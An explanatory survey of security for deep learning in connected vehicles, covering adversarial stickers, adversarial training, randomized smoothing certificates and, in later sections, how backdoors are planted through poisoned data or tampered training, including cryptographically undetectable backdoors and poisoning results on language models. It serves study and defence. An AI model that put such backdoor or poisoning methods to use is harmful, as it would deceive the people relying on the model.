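# Integrity and robustness of deep learning in connected vehicles and their data networks

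## How connected vehicles use learned models, and what can go wrong

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle that exchanges data with the outside world. V2X ("vehicle to everything") is its radio communication with other vehicles, roadside units (such as transmitters at traffic lights) or networks. Much of what the vehicle does with its data depends on deep learning. In deep learning, engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing out its rules. A training program then adjusts the parameters of a large neural network until its outputs match the examples well enough, and the resulting network is called the model.

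Whether anyone can rely on a model depends largely on integrity and robustness. Integrity is the guarantee that data, a model or its outputs are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its input changes, whether by chance (natural robustness) or because an attacker changed it (adversarial robustness). Ordinary software raises the same concerns, but most of the problems with models come from the different way they are made.

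### The training loop

Manufacturers update their models in a cycle that the industry calls a data engine or data flywheel. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, describes the core steps. The system flags wrong predictions from vehicles in use, annotators relabel the recordings, the developer retrains the model, and the new version goes back to the fleet.

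The cycle begins with recording. A vehicle cannot upload everything its cameras capture, so its software records only when particular events occur. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Tesla has over 200 such recording rules, which detect discrepancies in the predicted position, speed or acceleration of surrounding objects. For a traffic-sign recogniser, a model that identifies the type of sign in a camera image, one rule might trigger a recording whenever the model returns "80" on a road where the map gives a speed limit of 50.

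The next step is to select and label the recordings. A label is the right answer attached to a recording, such as "stop". Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which models that process both images and text choose which recordings to keep. Other models then label vehicles, lanes, traffic lights and signs, and human experts check the difficult scenes. A model trained on this data therefore learns partly from labels that other models produced.

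Training often starts from a pretrained network, which somebody else has already trained on a large, general collection of data. In *DriveFoundry*, a driving project at the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge using Qwen, a family of openly available models, along with other open-source models and a public driving dataset. They say they used these only for research and evaluation, so the example illustrates how developers work but doesn't show what software is in cars on sale.

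In the platforms that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) covers, new recordings arriving in the cloud automatically start a training job, the resulting candidate model goes into a repository, and updates reach the vehicles in stages. According to the V-model paper, Tesla first runs a new network in shadow mode, where it computes outputs in customers' cars without controlling them. Once a model is deployed, the vehicles record again, and the model's output helps decide what they record. An error that meets none of the recording rules can therefore survive many rounds of training.

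In federated learning, a variant of the loop, each vehicle computes an update to a shared model from its own data, and a server combines the updates without collecting the raw data. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes this for a model that detects attacks over V2X. Because a hijacked vehicle could send a corrupted update, the proposed server discards updates that differ strongly from the majority. This protection works only while attackers control less than a certain share of the fleet. The data may also not stay secret, because an attacker who obtains the updates may be able to reconstruct data from them. *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (2025) addresses this risk with encryption.

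### Where the models sit

The sign recogniser is part of perception, the functions that turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019), an early survey of attacks on machine learning in vehicles, placed perception first in a chain of four steps. The next three are predicting what other road users will do, planning the route and manoeuvre, and controlling the vehicle. These steps are less separate in newer designs. Abbaspour and colleagues report a move towards systems trained as a whole, from sensor to driving path, and some of these produce no explicit list of perceived objects. Engineers investigating a wrong manoeuvre then have fewer intermediate results to examine.

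In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data or detections so that each can perceive more than its own sensors allow. Suppose a parked van hides a cyclist from an approaching car. A second car on the far side of the junction detects the cyclist and transmits the position, and the first car's object detector merges this report with its own camera and radar data. The first car can now account for the hidden cyclist, but its detector's output depends partly on hardware and software that its manufacturer never built or tested.

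Jain, Tihanyi and Ferrag (2024), in *Securing Tomorrow's Smart Cities*, list further uses. Intrusion detection models analyse traffic on vehicle networks and flag unusual behaviour, such as attempted unauthorised access. Fleet analytics, which runs mostly in the cloud, forecasts congestion and predicts which components will fail. Other models monitor the driver for signs of fatigue.

Jain and colleagues also describe language models in vehicles, which at that time were used mainly as voice assistants and to interpret traffic reports. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a more recent use in driving itself. Vision-language-action models convert camera images directly into a driving path and can explain the decision in words.

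A server can take days to analyse fleet data, but a vehicle that must brake for a pedestrian cannot wait for a reply from a distant computer. *Deep Learning for IoT Big Data and Streaming Analytics* (Mohammadi, Al-Fuqaha and colleagues, 2017), an early survey of deep learning for everyday devices with sensors and a network connection (the Internet of Things), gave this delay as the reason to keep fast decisions on board. Training still takes place largely in the data centre and driving decisions in the car, so an attacker may reach one place without touching the other.

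### Four mishaps and the terms for them

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from the German Federal Office for Information Security, applies the three classic goals of information security to learned models. The paper is now dated, but its definitions are still useful. Integrity, as above, concerns correctness and tampering. Availability is the guarantee that people can use a service or its data as intended. Confidentiality is the protection of data against unauthorised access.

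Four mishaps with the sign recogniser show how these goals differ from one another and from robustness.

Without using a computer, an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign and cause a vehicle's sign recogniser to classify it as a speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. The wrong output is a loss of integrity, and it shows that the model has too little adversarial robustness.

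In the second case, the sign is clean, but someone with access to the training images has changed some of their labels. This is data poisoning, tampering with training data to change what the model does. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The model performs as well as before on every image without the trigger.

If heavy rain blurs the camera image and the recogniser misses a road sign, the failure is one of natural robustness because no attacker caused it. Its seriousness depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions an automated driving function is designed for. The model falls short of its specification if the domain includes heavy rain; otherwise, the fault lies in using the function in that weather. Qayyum and colleagues cite a recommendation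 from SAE, the engineers' association that coined the definition, that the vehicle should monitor its domain while driving.

Finally, the recordings used to train the recogniser include times and positions, and a leak reveals where one driver spent each night. The recogniser still reads every sign correctly, but confidentiality has failed, and so has the driver's privacy, meaning protection against others learning or using personal facts without good reason. The two often fail together, but a competitor who steals the model's parameters breaches confidentiality and may learn nothing about any person. Privacy can also fail without a breach of confidentiality because, as Qayyum and colleagues pointed out, vehicles regularly broadcast safety messages with their position and speed, which anyone within radio range can collect. Removing names gives limited protection because others can re-identify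 anonymised data, as Mohammadi and colleagues warned in 2017. Differential privacy is a stricter tool that mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what an algorithm releases.

An overloaded computer that returned no sign at all would have an availability problem. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel note that researchers also count poisoning that spoils a model's overall accuracy as an attack on availability, even though the model still returns answers.

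### Data nobody can read through, parameters nobody can review

A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and there is too much of that data to inspect. In 2017, Mohammadi and colleagues still counted the lack of large real-world datasets among the main obstacles to deep learning in connected devices. Driving data is now plentiful. In a later revision of their paper, Abbaspour and colleagues report secondhand that by early 2026 Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and Waymo over 100 million autonomous miles, from which a separate "critic" model picks out poor driving. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is 300 million hours. Even if Tesla kept only a thousandth of that as video, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to watch it.

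The quantity of data matters because errors in it can be common and harmful. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel cite studies of existing datasets in which up to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, without any malicious tampering. Models can also learn accidental correlations in the data. If most stop signs in a collection stand in front of trees, a model may learn to treat foliage as part of a stop sign. Mohammadi and colleagues raised the same concern about tampering, because a network that extracts its features from raw data can learn from any invalid data it receives. They suggested using a second model to monitor the data, which helps with the volume but means that the second model must be trusted too.

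Nobody can review a trained model line by line as a programmer reviews ordinary code. VGG-16, an image-recognition network that Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel use as an example, has about 135 million parameters, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "eight sides and red means stop". Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each. That is 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible images. Photographs of real streets are a tiny fraction of these. Testing the model on photographs held back from training gives an estimate of how well it performs on similar photographs, but doesn't guarantee how it will perform on any other images.

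Engineers could choose a model that people can read, such as a decision tree. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel found that such models often do at least as well as neural networks on tabular data in medicine or finance. They could not compete on camera images, so engineers had to give up readability to get a perception model that works.

The two dependencies make each other worse. If auditors could read a model's parameters, they would find the effect of a poisoned label there, and the unread data would matter less. They would also worry less about the parameters if they could vouch for every recording. Because they can do neither, they detect tampering mainly when the model behaves wrongly, and a well-made backdoor causes no wrong behaviour until its trigger appears.

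### The attacker's position

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Calling a model "secure" means little unless these points are specified.

An attacker's access depends on who they are. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, an early overview, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) named four parties who might be untrustworthy: the cloud operator who runs the training, the supplier of models and data, the manufacturer, and the user. They counted 15 possible threat models, one for each combination with at least one untrustworthy party (2⁴ − 1). Strangers can attack too. A passer-by with a sticker can alter only the scene in front of the camera, and only once the car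 is on the road, whereas a labelling contractor has access to the data long before that. In the shared object detector, a hijacked vehicle that still holds a valid certificate is hard to catch. As Qayyum and colleagues observed, its messages pass every check of the sender's identity, so only their content can reveal the attack.

Researchers also have to state the perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much they assume an attacker can change an input. This might be the largest change allowed to any pixel, or the area that a sticker may cover. A defence that works under a small budget may fail under a larger one.

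A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's parameters, while a black-box attack does not. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel prefer "grey-box" for the second kind, because the attacker usually needs at least some idea of the design and the training data. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can prepare the alteration on a substitute model and it will often still work on the real one. This is called a transfer attack. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Berghoff et al. follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

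The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts effects on the model's output or on the vehicle's behaviour. Suppose a sticker makes the recogniser misread eight images out of ten, but the car combines many images with a map and still applies the correct speed limit every time. The attack success rate is then 80 per cent for the model's outputs and zero for the vehicle function as a whole.

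The effort an attack takes matters as much as whether it is feasible. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel argue that a sensible attacker will take the easiest route to the goal, whether or not it involves AI, and someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can simply remove the sign. This is a fair objection to some of the more elaborate sticker scenarios, but it applies less to attacks that scale. Someone has to put up a sticker at the roadside, and it affects only that place, whereas a poisoned dataset can affect every vehicle that receives the next update if the tampering goes unnoticed.

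### Safeguards along the life cycle

Surveys before 2020 concentrated on model-level attacks and defences. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel instead followed an AI system from initial planning to daily use, with traffic signs as one example. The table applies the phases of that life cycle to the sign recogniser.

| Phase | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets the required accuracy and robustness; chooses software and perhaps a pretrained network | The pretrained network contains a backdoor, or the software a flaw |
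| Data acquisition | Collects, labels and prepares images | Labels are wrong by accident or design; night scenes are missing |
| Training | Runs the training program, often on rented computers | An intruder changes the data, the settings or the parameters |
| Testing | Measures performance on held-back images | Overall accuracy hides a failure that affects stop signs alone |
| Operation | Connects the model to cameras and vehicle functions | Stickers, rain, or an attack on the software around the model |

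No single safeguard covers all five rows. Digital signatures reveal changes to data and models in transit or storage, but they do not show whether an image was labelled correctly before it was signed. Background checks on staff do not stop an outsider from using a sticker to fool the model. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training set, hardens the model against the kinds of alteration the developer anticipated. Two recognisers running side by side can check each other, but a transfer attack may fool both, so they should differ in design and training data. A car that drives with nobody in charge cannot hand doubtful cases to a human.

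The 2020 analysis therefore concluded that single protective measures are not sufficient and that developers must combine legal, organisational and technical ones, with defences inside the model as the last line. It based this on the fact that adaptive attackers had been able to get round every published AI-specific defence. Later defences might have fared better, but five years on, Vassilev and colleagues still described effective attacks against all phases of the life cycle and devoted part of their taxonomy to the limits of common mitigations.

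One of the paper's recommendations has fared less well. It called for small models and separate modules in safety-critical uses because people can analyse them more easily, but developers have been moving towards driving systems trained as a whole.

They also raised a question for the future about models that developers keep training on fresh data. Attackers might get better opportunities to poison such a model, and a robustness result would hold only for the version tested. They proposed setting regular checkpoints and repeating the evaluation at each, possibly at high cost. Tesla's loop, as the V-model paper describes it, provides such checkpoints, since retraining happens offline and each version is tested before release. Training jobs that start whenever data arrive make it more important to repeat the evaluation, because the car may no longer be running the model that was tested before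 the last update.

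## What theory says about attacks on trained models

Even repeated testing cannot try most of the images a camera could deliver. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, or show that a certain kind of inspection must fail. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and many proofs about attacks concern models far simpler than the ones in a car.

### How small changes add up

The simplest model that could recognise a stop sign computes a score. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

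w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else". Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score, so the total drop is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

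With 10,000 input values, an average |w| of 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the score drops by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.01 is hardly visible, yet a drop of 1 reverses every decision whose score was between 0 and 1. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of the drop the attacker causes. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

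Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For deep networks, they replaced the weights with the slope of the training loss at the given image. Changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified a photograph.

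This explains only part of the weakness of deep networks, because they do not compute one linear score. A typical image network behaves linearly within small regions of the space of possible images, and each region has its own weights. The argument would carry over directly if the original image and the attacked one lay in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that moving in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than moving in a random direction. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

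### Predictive but fragile features

According to a rival theory, the vulnerability comes from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over images x is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Some features are useful but fragile. For example, a faint texture in the paint of stop signs might predict the label well, even though people never notice it and a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it. Because training rewards only accuracy, the model uses such features like any others.

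To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each picture slightly so that a trained model classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A fresh model trained on it still classified 63.3 per cent of untouched test photographs correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs. This would also explain transfer attacks, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features.

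They did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some do not. They repeated the experiment and got 62.0 per cent accuracy. They also made alterations that fooled one model but did not affect models of the same design with different random starting values. Training on those gave 11.3 per cent, hardly better than guessing. They call these cases bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of parameters. When they allowed changes of up to 3/255 of the pixel range, roughly 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary model left the other models' outputs almost unchanged. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2 per cent.

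Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile patterns should count as features, since a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

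In a vehicle, a second recogniser with different parameters should catch many bugs, and retraining may remove them by accident. Neither helps much against an attack on a fragile feature that both models learned from the same roads.

### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training does not ask for robustness, developers can change what it asks for. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

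min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The innermost term, L, is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the right one. The model has parameters θ and receives an image x, whose correct label is y. The attacker adds a change δ from the set Δ of all changes within the perturbation budget, and "max" selects the one that increases the loss most. The formula averages this worst-case loss over the labelled images, and "min" stands for the developer's search for the parameters that keep the average as low as possible.

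In practice, the training program searches for a harmful change to each image, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats. Finding the change that maximizes the loss is usually too hard with a deep network, so the program uses the worst change it can find. For the same reason, robust accuracy measured with a known attack is optimistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, notes that a stronger attack can still lower it.

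Crawford and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show what this training achieves.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training makes models much more robust, but the gain shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. Adding random noise during training does not replace it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with noise on handwritten digits, adversarial examples still caused error rates of 86 to 90 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent after adversarial training. Removing non-robust features from the training data is not enough either. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. In Crawford and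 colleagues' replication, however, such a model was right only 2.0 per cent of the time at a budget of 8/255.

Engineers have to choose Δ, the set of input changes to consider, because the mathematics does not determine it. If Δ contains only small changes to each pixel, it excludes a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In the table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a loss is unavoidable for some data.

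In one theoretical example, a strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 per cent of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each of which averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so the sign of the strong feature still matches the label 95 per cent of the time.

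No classifier can avoid this problem. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a normal input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so any classifier must give both the same answer. The first kind makes up 95 per cent of inputs under attack, and the second kind makes up 5 per cent of normal inputs. Each percentage point of error on normal inputs therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on normal inputs can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. If it is 96 per cent accurate on normal inputs, the limit is 76 per cent. A classifier that relies on the strong feature alone is 95 per cent accurate in both cases.

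The main objection is that this trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not apply to photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) took measurements on image datasets and proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes lie far enough apart. It concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. However, the measurements covered only the pictures in the datasets, not every picture that could occur. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts another reply, from Preetum Nakkiran, that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision rule and accuracy falls when the model is too simple to represent it.

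Recent theory has not settled whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models, adversarial training causes a fixed loss of accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the loss of accuracy by letting the model fail on a small share of the possible changes to its input. This approach suits rain or sensor noise better than attacks, because an attacker will look for the changes on which the model fails.

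The proofs and the replies are compatible because the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is unavoidable for some data but not for all. The theorems do not establish which kind of data a fleet records, so a developer who claims robustness should also report ordinary accuracy for the same version of the model. Later experiments measure how robust training affects driving models.

### A certificate and its radius

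Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not provide a certificate, which is a guarantee that no perturbation within a given radius will change the model's prediction on a particular image. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to obtain certificates for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version of the guarantee in general use. Earlier proofs, some of which drew on differential privacy, had given smaller radii.

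The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model classifies each copy, and the most frequent class becomes the answer. Call the probability of that class pA and the probability of the runner-up pB. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

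The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. However irregular the model is, a move of length R can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most R/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. In the example, R/σ is 2.33, so at the edge of the radius both probabilities could have reached 0.5, and beyond it the prediction might change to the runner-up class.

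R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. An input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 allows all of them to change by 0.003 each, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Alternatively, it allows one value to change from its minimum to its maximum, but not two.

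A sticker can change an image by far more than this limit. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of the 1,200 colour values by half their range, the distance is √(1,200 × 0.5²), or about 17.3, roughly 15 times the radius. With the same probabilities, R grows in proportion to σ, so extending R to 17.3 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7.4. That is more than seven times the difference between black and white, and would make any sign unrecognisable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing methods for other shapes of change, but someone still has to specify the shape beforehand.

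The certificate also fails to detect false messages, but for a different reason. If a hijacked vehicle tells the car that a cyclist is hidden behind a van when there is none, the false report is already part of the input when the certificate is computed. The certificate can show that the detector would give the same answer if the reported position changed slightly, but it can't show that the cyclist exists.

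The method also requires a lot of computation. Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, so the developer estimates them from a limited number of runs and uses cautious bounds. To be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99, the developer needs 688 runs even if they all give the same answer, because 0.99 to the power of 688 is just under 0.001. A camera that delivers 30 images a second would then need over 20,000 runs a second. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the method usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and criticises it because a small chance of a false certificate always remains. The paper proposes a rival method without random votes, which may bias its comparison, but the amount of computation that repeated runs require is hard to dispute.

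The base model also has to work on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if developers train the model only on clean images. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, so a car that saves time by running the base model once per image has no guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, meaning that the vote was both correct and provably stable for about half of the test pictures. The other half were not necessarily vulnerable, since certificates tend to be cautious. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied the method to measurements of network traffic. In every test, the model resisted transfer attacks better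 than the certificate guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points, although the two figures count failures differently and an adaptive attack might narrow the gap. For models that combine images with language, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image part but not the text. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues more generally that a certificate is not yet enough to show that a model is secure.

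### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

So far the attacker has altered inputs to an honestly trained model. The prospects for proof are worse when the attacker trains the model.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input so that the model returns the answer the company wants. In their theorem, "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They proved two versions, which differ in their assumptions and coverage.

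The first version works for any model, but only against a customer who can only submit inputs and observe the answers. The backdoor responds to inputs that carry a valid digital signature in their fine details. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Without the key, the customer cannot find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse (one-way functions), as does much of modern cryptography. An expert who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

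In the second version, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The customer may examine everything, including all the parameters and the training data, and still not detect the tampering. The proof covers two kinds of small network, one built on random Fourier features (random wave patterns computed from the input) and one with a single hidden layer of random units. For the first, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the second, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

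The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor under these conditions, but it is not evidence that any production network contains one. The networks in the second version keep their random first layer, whereas developers of a modern object detector adjust all the layers over many rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Where the theorem applies, however, finding no backdoor on inspection is not evidence that the model has none.

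Later researchers have tried to extend the theory to real networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend undetectability to modern image classifiers. It also reviews a construction for language models in which only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor, although inspection might still reveal that a backdoor exists. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a construction for deep networks and a basic implementation. The restriction to shallow networks may therefore not last, so a safety argument should not depend on it.

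Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The model learns the backdoor from labelled examples that show which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

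However, the defender needs full access to the model and a good supply of inputs already identified as triggers or harmless. A manufacturer may have no triggers before an incident. The result still gives manufacturers a reason to distinguish between two suppliers they might otherwise treat alike. A labelling contractor who can change only labels cannot plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor, but the company that runs the training might be able to, because it controls the random numbers and the final parameters.

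### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that cleans a model's answers without looking for a backdoor. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

The idea comes from correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong result for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute 7 + u, then 5 − u, and then the sum of the two results. The chance that at least one of the three steps fails is at most 45 per cent, so the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

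For a model whose correct answers follow a nearly linear rule, the defence queries the model at two random points on a straight line through the input and extrapolates from those answers to estimate the answer for the input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answer for the input, but corrupting its answers at most random points would make the model inaccurate enough for the owner to detect with ordinary tests.

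Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it evaluates the model only at points close to the input. A malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen image, so that the majority vote over those points is stable but wrong. The 2022 paper proposed smoothing as a partial remedy but warned that a trainer who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

The proofs in the 2024 paper require the inputs to follow a known distribution and the correct answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one other well-behaved type of function. No one has shown that "this image contains a stop sign" is such a function of the pixels, and it almost certainly isn't linear. The basic linear method also requires the original model to be 20n times as precise as the cleaned answer, where n is the number of input values. For the image above, that is a factor of about three million.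 Another version in the paper needs much less precision but assumes that the errors in the true labels are harmless noise. The method might suit a fleet model that predicts wear from a few measurements, if the relationship is nearly linear, but it is still only an idea for camera perception.

### What proofs can settle for a vehicle

A smoothing certificate can show that one version of a recogniser will keep its answer for one image under every change within a stated distance, subject to a small statistical error in the vote. The car has to compute a new certificate for each new image. If a developer reports that 90 per cent of images are certifiable, that figure comes from a test sample, and its reliability depends on how well the sample represents the operational design domain.

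The backdoor theorems imply that a manufacturer cannot rely on inspection alone to accept a model from a supplier it does not trust. It needs control over the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the training ran as agreed. They conceded that this is expensive and only helps if the customer already knows which training method to prescribe.

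How these attacks work on the road still has to be determined by experiment. No theorem predicts how large a sticker looks from 40 metres in low sun, or whether a wrong answer in three images out of ten makes the car brake. Kaneko's proof also doesn't establish how many altered labels an attacker needs to plant a working backdoor, or whether the usual checks on a driving dataset would catch them.

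## Experiments that tamper with training data

Researchers poison datasets because nobody can calculate in advance how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a working backdoor in a driving model. They train one model on clean data and another on a poisoned copy, then compare both on ordinary inputs and on inputs that contain the backdoor's trigger.

### How a model learns a backdoor

The classic experiment is *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They added a small sticker to some stop signs in a collection of US road sign photographs and relabelled those images "speed limit". The network trained on this collection read ordinary signs about as well as one trained on the unaltered images, but it classified more than 90 per cent of the stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Part of this backdoor survived when they retrained the network for another task. They assumed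 a customer who outsources the training or downloads a pretrained network, which gives the attacker full control over the data and the training program.

A linear score, w·x, shows why clean accuracy barely changes. Suppose the trigger is a white square in a corner that is black in every ordinary image. Black pixels have the value 0, so the weights for that corner add nothing to an ordinary image's score, however large they are. Training can therefore set them to fit the poisoned examples while barely changing the other weights. When the square appears, its pixels have the value 1, and their weights push the score towards the attacker's class.

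Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested data poisoning on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing. They stamped a white square on 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the 8,000 training images and gave those images one chosen label. The attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 per cent in every test, even with linear models. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits and 3.3 points for clothing.

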